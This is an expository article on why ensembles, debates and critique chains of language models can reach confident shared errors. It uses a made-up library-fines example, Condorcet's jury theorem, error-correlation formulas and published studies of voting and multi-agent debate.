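# Confident collective error in language model ensembles and critique chains

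## How groups of language models answer and check

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most systems choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. It can also state a false answer as fluently and confidently as a true one. Developers have tried to deal with both problems by using models in groups. They may ask several models the same question, or ask one model many times, and take the most common answer. They may also have models criticise one another's work until an answer withstands the criticism. People then tend to take agreement in the group as a sign that the answer is right.

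Agreement among models is often a good sign, but models can also agree because of a *shared error*, where two or more of them make the same mistake on the same question. If every member of a group gives the same wrong answer, the result is a *wrong consensus*. Whether a group can catch a shared error depends on what its members can see and what happens to their answers. Four common arrangements differ on both points.

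A made-up question helps to compare them. A town library abolished fines for late returns on 1 June. It recorded 4,200 loans in May and 5,040 in June. The 840 extra loans were all e-books, which the library began to count only in June. Readers had borrowed just as many e-books in May, so lending did not rise. A councillor asks by what percentage abolishing the fines raised lending, which wrongly presupposes that lending rose. The natural answer from the two totals is 20 per cent, since 840 is a fifth of 4,200. A careful model might object that two monthly totals cannot show a cause, and some of today's models would. The example is about what happens when no model objects, or when the one that does is outnumbered.

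### Repeated sampling with a majority vote

The simplest arrangement needs only one model. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes how to do this. The researchers gave the model a few worked examples that show the reasoning before each answer, then sampled many solutions to a new question, with enough randomness for the reasoning to vary. They discarded the reasoning and chose the most common final answer. This rule is called *majority vote*, although the winner needs only more votes than any other answer. The samples together form a *panel*. A panel can be several models or several samples from one model, as long as they answer the same question and something combines their answers.

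Wang and colleagues based the method on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers.

With 40 samples per question, the gains were large for the time. Google's PaLM-540B went from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 75.3 to 81.6 per cent on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of general knowledge. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 went from 60.1 to 78.0 per cent on GSM8K. Voting helps little when the samples hardly ever contain the right answer. The small model UL2-20B rose only from 4.1 to 7.3 per cent on GSM8K, and on a puzzle about the last letters of four words it scored zero with both one answer and forty.

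Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its solution. For PaLM on GSM8K, this gave 74.1 per cent accuracy, against 74.4 for an unweighted count. The model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions, so the probabilities were a poor guide to which were right.

In the library example, suppose 37 of 40 samples divide 840 by 4,200 and answer 20 per cent, while three mistakenly divide by 5,040 and answer 16.7. The vote discards the three errors and returns 20 per cent, as Wang and colleagues designed it to do. This works because only a few samples made those errors, but the vote can't remove the false premise, which every sample took from the question. If one sample noted that the June total might include something new but still answered 20, the note would be lost, because the program that counts the votes reads only the final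 number.

### A panel of different models

In a mixed panel, models from different developers answer the same question independently. A vote, or another model that reads all the answers, then determines the result. The idea is that models with different training should make different mistakes, so that one catches errors another misses.

In early work, Wang and colleagues found that combining several models did much worse than sampling repeatedly from a single one. A plausible reason is that the models of 2022 differed a lot in strength, and the weak ones made the vote less accurate. The result may therefore not hold for panels whose members are about equally good.

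In the library case, three models from three companies all answer 20 per cent. They worked from the same two totals and the same wording, and more varied training could not have supplied what the library counted in June. Their agreement may therefore be no stronger evidence than 37 samples out of 40, despite the different makers. Mixing models can help when they share an error because they were trained alike, but not when they share it because they were given the same misleading question.

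### Multi-agent debate

In *multi-agent debate*, the models read one another's answers and arguments and then revise their own. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) ran it mostly with three copies of the ChatGPT model gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Each copy first answered alone. The program then pasted the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt and asked for an updated answer, and it could repeat this for any number of rounds. Prompts that made the models less likely to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers.

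The first experiments compared debate with three methods that use less computation. The chess-quality row gives a score from the chess engine Stockfish, and the other rows give percentages. Du and colleagues did not run a vote on the last three tasks.

| Task | One model | One model criticising its own answer | Three copies, majority vote | Three copies, two rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
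| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Quality of chess moves | 91.4 | 102.1 | 102.2 | 122.9 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9 | 57.7 | – | 71.1 |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |
| Legality of chess moves | 29.3 | 38.8 | – | 45.2 |

Debate came first on every task, but some of these gaps are thin. The arithmetic, school mathematics and exam tests had only a hundred questions each. On school mathematics the margin of error was about four points either way, as large as the lead of debate over the vote. The debaters also wrote more text than the voters, so part of the gain may come from extra computation. The arithmetic result is much clearer. Later evaluations have been less kind to the method: several found no reliable advantage over one well-prompted model or repeated sampling, according to the survey of earlier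 work by Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*

Du and colleagues found cases in which every copy began with a wrong answer but the group reached the right one through debate, which a vote could not have done. In a small trial on 20 school problems, Google's Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two in debate solved 17.

They also reported that debates usually ended in a single answer, which was not always correct, and that the models would still confidently affirm that it was right and matched everyone else's. Asking the models how confident they were did not help, because copies that disagreed about an uncertain fact each reported high confidence. When all copies gave the same answer from the start, it was very hard to persuade one of them to change it. Du and colleagues suggested using this resistance to measure how sure a model is. That may well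 work, but a model can be just as sure of an error that all the copies share as it is of a fact.

In the library example, suppose that two copies answer 20 per cent and the third answers 16.7. The third reads the others' answers, finds that it divided by the wrong number, and changes to 20. In the next round, all three affirm 20 per cent and note that they agree. The result looks well tested because the exchange corrected a real error. If the third copy had instead objected that something else might have changed in June, it would have been the only one to disagree with two confident calculations, and Du and colleagues described their models as relatively "agreeable".

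"Debate" also refers to a different procedure, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, who then decides. According to Qian, debate before a judge is for oversight and should help the judge assess answers that he or she could not produce or verify alone, whereas debate in which models revise their own answers is meant to produce a better joint answer. The difference affects what agreement means, because opponents before a judge never have to agree. A model told to attack "20 per cent" might well challenge the premise, though the judge would still have to find out whether the objection is true. The success or failure of one procedure is therefore weak evidence about the other, and "multi-agent debate" here always means the kind in which models revise their answers.

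### A critique chain that ends in a judge model

In a *critique chain*, one model drafts an answer, a second receives the question and the draft with instructions to find faults, and the first model or a third revises the draft. A *judge model*, a language model that marks another model's output as right or wrong or as better or worse, then approves the text or sends it back. One model can play all these roles under different instructions. The shortest critique chain is the self-criticism in the table above, which helped on arithmetic and appeared to hurt on the exam questions.

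The errors a judge model can catch depend on what it compares the text with. For the biographies, Du and colleagues had ChatGPT compare each text with a list of facts from Wikipedia and reply yes, no or uncertain. The models that wrote the biographies had not produced this list, but it had gaps. Du and colleagues left out the items marked uncertain, and an invented claim went unchecked if the list had no entry on it.

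In the library chain the judge has no such list. The draft reads "Lending rose by 20 per cent." The critic objects that it gives no baseline or calculation, and the reviser adds both. The judge repeats the division, gets 20, and approves the answer. None of the models has checked the premise, but the councillor receives a longer, better documented answer with a record of corrections.

### Why people build such systems

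The main attraction of repeated sampling and debate is that they can improve answers without new training. Both work with a model that the user can reach only through its ordinary interface, and neither needs people to label data. They also give the user a warning signal. On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples behind the winning answer tracked accuracy closely, and they proposed treating low agreement as a sign of low model confidence. Both methods require more computation, although Wang and colleagues advised that five or ten samples bring most of the gain from repeated sampling.

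Commercial products now routinely run models in parallel. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, December 2025) describes a Google mode that explores several hypotheses at once. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes a setting named "ultra" that runs four agents in parallel by default, where an agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. Compared with the same model's ordinary results, ultra raised the score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 90.4 to 92.2 per cent, and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 88.8 to 91.9 per cent. It also generates more text. OpenAI says the agents work on parallel strands, which the system then combines, so the setting is closer to a division of labour than to a vote on one question.

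Google's Teamwork is closer to a critique chain. Google (2026) describes teams of agents that collaborate, criticise and iterate for hours or days. By November 2026 the company was offering the tools to outside users, as Google Research announced in *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork*.

### Grounds and assumptions

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin named the parts of an everyday argument, and his terms help describe what went wrong at the library. Someone makes a *claim* and supports it with facts, which Toulmin first called data and later writers call *grounds*. A *warrant* is the general rule that connects those facts to the claim, and *backing* is whatever supports the rule. A *qualifier* is a word such as "presumably" that indicates how firmly the claim holds, and a *rebuttal* is a set of circumstances in which the claim would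 fail.

Grounds are the facts, sources or calculations on which a claim rests. In the library answer, they are the two totals, the date of the change and the division. The warrant is that a rise right after a policy change is caused by that change. Nobody wrote down this warrant, or that the May and June totals count the same things. Both are *assumptions*, which are things an answer relies on without showing them, including what the question presupposes. A rebuttal such as "unless the library changed what it counts" would have made the second assumption explicit.

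All four arrangements handled the claim and the calculation with some care but did not examine the assumptions. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) propose a format for recording AI reasoning that has separate fields for warrants, qualifiers and rebuttals, so that hidden premises become visible. They illustrate the format with worked examples but have not yet measured whether it improves decisions. Writing an assumption down does not show whether it is true, so someone still has to test it.

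### Self-checks and verification

To find out what a test is worth, one can ask: could this check come out negative if the models share the mistake?

For a *self-check* the answer is no, or only by luck. A self-check is a review by the same model, or one with similar training, that uses only the text in front of it. It can catch a mistake the reviewer doesn't share, as when the other debaters' answers exposed the error of the debater who divided by 5,040. But a reviewer who shares the mistake has nothing to compare it with. Chang and Chang argue that when one model reasons, evaluates itself and votes among its own samples, every step draws on closely related probability distributions, so agreement may be evidence about the model but little evidence about the world. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and only data can show how often different models fail together.

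*Verification* is a test that relies on something outside the models and can fail when they are wrong, such as running code, using a proof checker, opening a source or taking a measurement. In an example from Google, Teamwork's agents proved Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, and the proof passed Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Lean would have rejected the proof even if all the agents had believed the same faulty step.

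A check covers only the claim it tests. If the councillor runs the library calculation as code, the computer returns 0.2 and the answer passes, because the division was correct. The claim that fines made the difference needs another test. The councillor can do this easily by opening the library's June report, which lists 840 e-book loans on a line that the May report does not have.

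## What probability theory says about models that agree

The case for asking several models rests on a theorem about juries, published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician. Condorcet showed that if each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority vote is more reliable than any one voter, and the majority of a large enough group is almost never wrong. The theorem assumes that the voters' errors are independent, a condition that panels of language models rarely meet.

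### Condorcet's jury theorem

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists five assumptions behind the theorem. There are exactly two alternatives, every voter picks one of them, all voters have the same probability p of being right, p is above one half, and the voters act independently, influenced neither by one another nor by any outside factor. If all this holds and the number of voters is odd, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows and approaches 1.

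Suppose three independent voters are each right with probability p. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The sum is 3p² − 2p³. If each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. With nine such voters, the figure is 90 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The more tosses there are, the more likely it is that most land on the correct side. If p is below one half, the coin is biased towards the wrong answer, and adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

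The problematic assumption is independence, which means that learning of one voter's mistake does not change the probability that the next voter made one. A secret ballot does not guarantee independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters who never communicate can still err together because of shared influences, such as the same witness reports, the same concepts and methods, or even heat and noise in the room. Language models that answer separately still receive the same question, and they may have been trained on much the same text.

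Dietrich and List (2004) give a courtroom example in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. An observer who knows that the defendant is guilty learns that the first ten jurors voted to acquit. The observer infers that the evidence was misleading and expects the eleventh juror, who heard the same evidence, to acquit as well. Under Condorcet's independence assumption, the first ten votes would not help the observer predict the eleventh.

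Dietrich and List replaced that assumption with a weaker one. In their model, the jurors' votes are independent once the evidence is fixed, and each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal observer would. They proved that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Adding jurors reduces the effect of individual misreadings, but it doesn't help when the evidence itself is misleading, as in the councillor's question about library fines.

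### A panel that faces two kinds of question

A made-up panel shows how much it can matter when models' errors are not independent. Nine models answer yes-or-no questions. On 80 per cent of the questions, each model is right 90 per cent of the time. On the other 20 per cent, something misleads them, perhaps a false premise or a popular myth, and each model is right only 20 per cent of the time. Within each kind of question, the models err independently. A user who cannot tell the two kinds apart sees only each model's average accuracy, which is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76 per cent.

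| | Nine independent models, each right 76% of the time | The panel with two kinds of question |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 95.8% | 80.3% |
| All nine are right | 8.5% | 31.0% |
| All nine are wrong | 0.0003% | 2.7% |
| Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 0.003% | 8.0% |

The majority is right on 99.9 per cent of the ordinary questions but only 2 per cent of the misleading ones, for a weighted average of 80.3 per cent. Voting still beats a single model, but by about four percentage points instead of the twenty expected if the models' errors were independent.

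The theorem is most misleading when the models are unanimous. On a misleading question each model is wrong with probability 0.8, so all nine are wrong with probability 0.8⁹, or 13.4 per cent. Such questions make up a fifth of the total, so all nine are wrong on 2.7 per cent of questions overall. They are all right on 31 per cent. About one unanimous verdict in twelve is therefore wrong, compared with one in 32,000 under independence.

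Adding more models would not fix this. A panel of five would score 80.5 per cent, slightly better than a panel of nine. As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches 80 per cent, because the vote ends up right on every ordinary question and wrong on every misleading one.

Whether independence or competence fails here depends on how the questions are grouped. Averaged over all questions, the models are competent (76 per cent is well above half) but not independent. Within each kind of question they are independent, but on the misleading kind they are not competent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between the theorem's two main assumptions. Independence becomes plausible only after one holds fixed every influence the voters share, and in some of the resulting cases most voters will be wrong. The Encyclopedia also discusses a milder requirement, that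 accuracy be a given distance above one half at least as often as it is the same distance below. The example fails even this requirement, because it has no questions with 80 per cent accuracy to offset those with 20 per cent.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that separate samples from a fixed model are independent when the question and settings stay the same. If the model has a 20 per cent chance of answering that question correctly, drawing more samples makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The vote very reliably selects the answer that the model favours.

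Engineers met the same problem decades ago. Some aircraft and railway systems run several programs, written by separate teams for the same task, in the hope that a bug in one will not appear in the others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled how such programs fail together. Their central idea, according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, is that some inputs are harder than others, so a randomly chosen program is more likely to fail on them. If the probability of failure on a given input is t, two separately written programs both fail on it with probability t². The average of t² over all inputs is larger than the square of the average t, and the difference is the variance of t.

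The same calculation works for any two models in the example. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.24², or 5.8 per cent, of the questions. The variance of the error rate between the two kinds of question adds 7.8 points, for a total of 13.6 per cent. This happens even if neither model copies the other. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reported in their review of the field, *Modelling software design diversity*, that the assumption of independent failures had proved untenable, so engineers have to assess how strongly the failures depend on one another, which is hard.

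### When two models accept the same false claim

Often the panel has just two models, one that makes a claim and another that checks it. In a simplified version, both models judge the same fixed claims. The dangerous case is a false claim that both accept, since neither flags it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) call this false agreement in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* and show what determines how often it happens.

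Consider only the claims that are false, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of them that each model wrongly accepts. (These are error rates, whereas p in Condorcet's theorem is an accuracy.) If the errors were independent, both models would accept a share p₁p₂. The *error correlation*, r, measures the departure from this. It is 0 when the models fail together exactly as often as independence predicts, and it rises as they fail together more often. Formally, r is the actual rate of joint errors minus p₁p₂, divided by the standard deviations of the two models' errors, which are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging the definition gives the rate of false agreement:

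p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose that each model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and that r is 0.3. The first term is 1 per cent and the second is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 per cent, so both models accept 3.7 per cent of the false claims. This modest correlation makes the rate nearly four times what it would be if the models' errors were independent. The second model rejects 63 per cent of the false claims that the first accepts, rather than 90 per cent.

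The error rates alone also limit false agreement. It cannot exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because the false claims that both models accept can't outnumber those that the more careful one accepts. It also cannot fall below p₁ + p₂ − 1 or below zero, whichever is higher. For example, two models that each accept 60 per cent of false claims must both accept at least 20 per cent of them. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of error rates of 10 and 5 per cent. Independence predicts 0.5 per cent false agreement, but the upper limit is 5 per cent, ten times as much. The models reach that limit at a correlation of only 0.69, where the weaker model misses every error that the better one makes. When error rates are unequal, then, the weaker model can be useless as a check on the better one even at a correlation well below 1.

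The formula also shows that a less correlated checker is not always better. If the first model still accepts 10 per cent of false claims, but its partner is replaced with one that halves the correlation to 0.15 and accepts 20 per cent, false agreement becomes 2 + 1.8 = 3.8 per cent, slightly worse than before. Choosing a checker therefore requires comparing both error rate and correlation.

Users usually want to know what share of the claims that passed both models are false, which also depends on how many were false to begin with. Suppose the two models in the first example each wrongly reject 10 per cent of true claims, again with a correlation of 0.3. Both then accept 83.7 per cent of true claims. If half of all claims are false, about 4 per cent of those that pass are false. If nine in ten are false, as might happen when a model proposes many speculative ideas, about 28 per cent of those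 that pass are false.

All these calculations need claims already known to be true or false, but Gorbett and colleagues found a lower bound on shared errors that can be computed without them. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and present the two separately. If both models accept both statements, they share an error whichever statement is true. The bound misses shared errors when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers look the same as correct ones. If two models both accept the false statement in ten pairs out of a hundred, and both also accept the true one in six of those ten, the method detects six shared errors and misses four.

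When a question has many possible answers, the formula gives the rate at which both models are wrong. This can be higher than the rate at which they agree on a wrong answer, because they may give different wrong answers. Repeated sampling with a vote relies on the gap between these two rates, which is smaller when the question is misleading.

### The effective number of votes

For panels of more than two, researchers often reduce the correlations to one figure, the *effective number of votes*. It is the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as the correlated panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes the formula from the statistician Leslie Kish. For k models with an average error correlation of r, it is:

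k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Each model scores 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Across questions, the average score of k independent models has variance v/k, where v is the variance of one model's score. If every pair of models has scores with correlation r, the variance is v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k instead. The effective number of votes is the number of independent models whose average score would have this same variance.

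In the example with two kinds of question, r is 0.43, so nine models count as about two votes. As k grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/r, which here is 2.3, and adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise it above that limit. Kohli found a similar correlation in real models, averaging 0.39 among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That gives 2.2 effective votes and a limit of 2.6.

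The formula describes the variance of an average, not the accuracy of a majority vote, so it does not imply that such a panel will be as accurate as two independent models. Two independent models that are each right 76 per cent of the time, and settle ties with a coin toss, are together right 76 per cent of the time, while the nine models in the example reach 80.3 per cent.

Correlated advisers can even produce a more accurate majority than independent ones. Sasahara and colleagues describe three advisers who are all right on 50 per cent of questions and all wrong on 20 per cent. On the remaining 30 per cent, two are right and one is wrong, and each adviser is the wrong one equally often. Each is therefore right 70 per cent of the time. Their correlation is 0.52, which leaves about one and a half effective votes, yet their majority is right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 78.4 per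 cent for three independent advisers of the same accuracy. The correlated advisers waste few correct votes because none of them is ever right alone.

Calculating a majority's accuracy from the correlation between voters requires an assumption about how errors are distributed across the whole group. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), an analysis of trading signals from three language models, assumes that each question has its own hidden probability of a correct answer and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution. Under that assumption, the accuracy of three better-than-chance voters falls steadily as correlation rises, from Condorcet's value to that of a single voter. The three advisers above don't meet the assumption, so the result need not apply to them. A low effective number of votes is a good reason to distrust a raw vote count, but it can't replace measuring how often the majority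 is right.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

The *all-wrong rate* is the share of questions on which every model in a panel is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) explains that no method of choosing among the models' answers can have an accuracy higher than one minus this rate. Majority votes, weighted votes and routers (programs that send each question to the model predicted to do best) all return an answer that some member gave, so they cannot return a right answer when every member is wrong.

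The limit applies only to methods that choose among existing answers. A model that reads those answers and writes a new one can avoid it, and in some of Du and colleagues' debates the copies reached a correct answer that none had given at first.

In the example with two kinds of question, all nine models are wrong together on 2.7 per cent of questions, so a perfect selector could reach 97.3 per cent accuracy. Majority voting reaches 80.3 per cent. Most of the gap comes from misleading questions on which one or two models are right but outvoted. Closing it would require identifying when the minority is right, which can't be done from the votes alone. A low all-wrong rate therefore shows that there is room for improvement, but not that any usable method can achieve it.

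One might hope to calculate the all-wrong rate from the correlations between pairs, which are easier to estimate. Chen proves that this is impossible for three or more models, using an example that can be laid out as four equally common questions:

| Question | Who is wrong in panel A | Who is wrong in panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | All three models |
| 2 | Models 1 and 2 | Model 1 |
| 3 | Models 1 and 3 | Model 2 |
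| 4 | Models 2 and 3 | Model 3 |

In both panels, each model is wrong on half the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, as it would be if the errors were independent. Every pairwise correlation is therefore zero, and both panels have three effective votes. Yet all three models are wrong together on a quarter of the questions in panel B and on none in panel A.

The majorities also differ, but in the opposite direction. Panel A's majority is right only on question 1, which makes it less accurate than any of its members, while panel B's is right on the other three questions. A perfect selector would be right every time with panel A and 75 per cent of the time with panel B. Comparing the models only in pairs would not reveal these differences.

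Pairwise correlation becomes a worse guide to how often all models fail together as more models are added. Chen considers a case in which every model fails on the same 5 per cent of questions, and each model independently errs on 10 per cent of the rest. The correlation between any two models' errors is then an unremarkable 0.31. Two models fail together on 6 per cent of questions, while nine or even a hundred fail together on 5 per cent. The Gaussian copula, a common statistical method, assumes that shared difficulty gradually raises or lowers the chance of error for all models. When fitted to the same pairs of models, it predicts an all-wrong rate that shrinks towards zero as models are added. Chen found a milder version of this mismatch in real data, where 67 models available in mid-2026 failed together on a set of mathematics problems more than twice as often as the method predicted.

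Chen advises measuring the all-wrong rate directly, by giving the whole panel questions with known answers and counting those that every model gets wrong. This takes no special mathematics but requires a fair number of questions. If the models never all fail on the same question in a set of 130, the true rate could still be nearly 3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

### Why good panels still look divided

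If agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, disagreement can also be less alarming than it looks. Sasahara and colleagues went back to Condorcet's ideal case, with independent advisers who are each right with the same probability p, and asked what a user of such a panel would see. They count a panel as split when at least two advisers stand on each side, so that a lone dissenter doesn't count. For k advisers, with q = 1 − p, the probability of a split is:

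1 − pᵏ⁻¹(p + kq) − qᵏ⁻¹(q + kp)

The two subtracted terms cover panels that are unanimous or one vote short of it, one term for the right answer and the other for the wrong answer. If 20 advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, their majority is right more than 99.999 per cent of the time, but they split on about 61 per cent of questions because two or more of them are likely to be wrong. In the ideal case, a larger panel is both more reliable and more often divided.

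Whether the chance of a split or the chance of a correct majority grows faster with panel size depends on whether p is above or below 80 per cent. In a large panel, each further adviser multiplies the chance of near-unanimity by roughly p and the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(pq). These factors are equal when p = 4q, or p = 0.8. At or above that accuracy, a correct majority is always more likely than a split. Below it, a split eventually becomes more likely, starting at 14 advisers for 70 per cent accuracy and at 6 for 60 per cent. The majority in those panels is still usually right. Fourteen advisers at 70 per cent accuracy split on 95 per cent of questions and have a correct majority on 94 per cent, so most questions produce both a split and a correct majority.

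In the ideal case, the probability that the majority is right depends only on its lead in votes, d, and equals 1/(1 + (q/p)ᵈ). When those 14 advisers divide eight to six, the probability is 84.5 per cent. A user who knows that p is above one half is therefore right to trust a narrow majority less than a wide one. The user can't learn this about p from the pattern of votes alone, because advisers who are right 10 per cent of the time produce each split exactly as often as advisers who are right 90 per cent of the time.

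Sasahara and colleagues suggest using the ideal case as a baseline, because a panel that splits less often than it should may be sharing errors. The nine models in the earlier example would split on 67 per cent of questions if they were independent and each right 76 per cent of the time, but they split on only 29 per cent. However, a mixture of easy and hard questions can produce such a shortfall even when nothing else links the models' errors, and sorting questions by difficulty usually requires knowing the answers. Correlated errors can also make splits more common. Sasahara and colleagues construct a panel of four advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time, whose errors have a correlation of 0.37. This panel splits on 40 per cent of questions, whereas independent advisers would split on 26 per cent.

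## What theory says about models that argue

The jury calculations cover models that answer separately. A theory of multi-agent debate also needs a rule for how one model's answer changes another's. Researchers have tried several rules. Under one, debate makes no difference on average. Under another, it strengthens support for the answer most models gave at first, and under a third, it makes the group more accurate. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the rules rest on different assumptions about what makes an answer persuasive.

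### Debate that changes nothing on average

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) describe each model by a set of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. The probability that the model gives an answer, which they call its belief in that answer, is the answer's number divided by the sum of all the numbers. The numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, from which the model draws a fresh set of probabilities each time it answers. After each round, every model counts the answers it has read, including its own, and adds each answer's count to that answer's number.

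Suppose three copies of a model face a question with one right and one wrong answer, and each starts with 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. Each copy is then right with probability 3/5, or 60 per cent. If two of the three answer correctly, every copy adds 2 to its first number and 1 to its second, and its belief in the right answer becomes 5/8. The first round can end in four ways:

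| Copies that answer correctly | Probability | Belief in the right answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |

The beliefs in the last column, weighted by their probabilities, average 60 per cent, which is where the copies began. The second round works the same way. Copies that reached 75 per cent now hold the numbers 6 and 2. On average 2.25 of the three will answer correctly, and (6 + 2.25)/11 is again 75 per cent. Copies that fell to 37.5 per cent will on average stay there. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, whatever has happened so far, is called a *martingale*. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

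Individual debates can still change the copies' belief in the right answer a lot. After two rounds, it can be anywhere from 27 to 82 per cent, and in about 23 per cent of debates the copies now favour the wrong answer, although they all began by favouring the right one. The accuracy of a majority vote among three copies also falls slightly, from 64.8 per cent on their first answers to 64.2 per cent after one exchange and 63.9 per cent after two, because copies that have read the same answers tend to err together. This fits Choi and colleagues' conclusion that most of the gains credited to debate come from the vote.

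The theorem requires each model's belief to equal the average belief of the models it reads, itself included. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition. Three copies in a line, where only the middle one reads both others, may not. In the paper's example, each copy starts with a 50 per cent belief in the correct answer and only the first answers correctly, which leaves beliefs of 50, 40 and 25 per cent. The middle copy is above the average of the three, so its belief will tend to fall. Uneven exchange can therefore move a model's belief away from the correct answer as well as towards it.

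Choi and colleagues tested the theorem by tracking the average accuracy of five copies of a model over five rounds, before any vote. They describe the results as essentially flat. That description fits Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on four of the seven tasks, where its accuracy moved by about a point or less. On formal logic, however, its accuracy fell from 49.4 to 40.5 per cent, so the theorem is at best an approximation for real models.

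Debate could improve on this if right answers lasted longer than wrong ones. When Choi and colleagues fixed each copy's answer once it was correct, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50 to 68 per cent. This requires the answer key, so they also tested two rules that used the majority answer instead. Under the first, a copy kept its answer if it matched the majority, and under the second, it adopted the majority answer 30 per cent of the time. After two rounds, both rules averaged about 76.3 per cent across the seven tasks, compared with 73.3 for ordinary debate and 76.9 for a plain vote on the first answers.

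### How similar models settle on one reading

In that model, a copy learns only how many others gave each answer. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, also consider what the answers convey. They suppose that a model first infers a *concept*, roughly an interpretation of the question, and then writes an answer that fits it. The other models' answers serve as clues to the right concept. After reading n answers, a model gives each concept θ a weight proportional to

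P(θ) · P(x | θ) · P(z₁ | θ) · … · P(zₙ | θ)

Here x is the question and z₁ to zₙ are the answers. The first two factors represent what the model would answer alone, and the rest represent the group's influence. Because the factors multiply, repetition has a large effect.

In the library example, suppose a careful copy starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the two monthly totals don't count the same things, and that a model is twice as likely to answer "20 per cent" if it thinks they do. Four such answers cut the odds to 9 to 16, so the copy considers the wrong reading more likely. Seven cut them to 9 to 128, which leaves the right reading with about 7 per cent. The formula counts each repetition as new evidence, even if the other copies all made the same assumption for the same reason.

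Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar answers grows, the next answer comes to depend only on the concept behind them, and not on the dissenting answers or the question. They also prove that as the number of identical models grows, the chance that another round changes the leading concept approaches zero. Both theorems describe limits, and real panels usually have three to twelve members, but the library numbers show that a handful can be enough.

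The majority's concept may be wrong. Estornell and Liu define a *misconception* as a false concept that a model treats as a better explanation than the true concept for more than half the questions that come from the true concept. They prove that the more members share the same misconception, the lower the group's expected accuracy at the end of the debate. They also argue, but do not prove, that adding models is unlikely to help, because models learn from much the same data.

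They propose three changes to the procedure. *Diversity pruning* passes on only the answers that differ most from one another. *Quality pruning* passes on those closest in meaning to the question. In *misconception refutation*, a model lists the errors in an answer, refutes them and makes a minimal correction. With six copies of GPT-3.5 and ten rounds, the three changes together raised accuracy on high-school exam questions to 79 per cent, from 74 with ordinary debate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, accuracy rose from 63 to 69 per cent. Six copies of Mistral 7B gained only one point on the exam questions, which brought them back to the score of a single copy. Some of the changes lowered accuracy when used alone.

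These gains are real for models from 2022 to 2024, but none of the three methods adds information from outside the group. Refutation is a self-check, and pruning can protect a dissenting answer only if some model has given one. No model will have done so if every copy uses the library's totals.

### When one correct answer is enough

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, use the same formula and reach a much more hopeful result. They conclude that the group's expected accuracy rises with every round, and ends above that of a vote on the first answers, if at least one first answer fits the true concept better than any other concept. This improvement does not guarantee that the group reaches the truth.

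Hu and colleagues differ from Estornell and Liu mainly in assuming that every model assigns the question a higher probability under the true concept than under any false one. This assumption rules out misconceptions by definition. They also assume that the models' answers are independent once the concept is fixed, but acknowledge that copying or strong shared biases may violate this.

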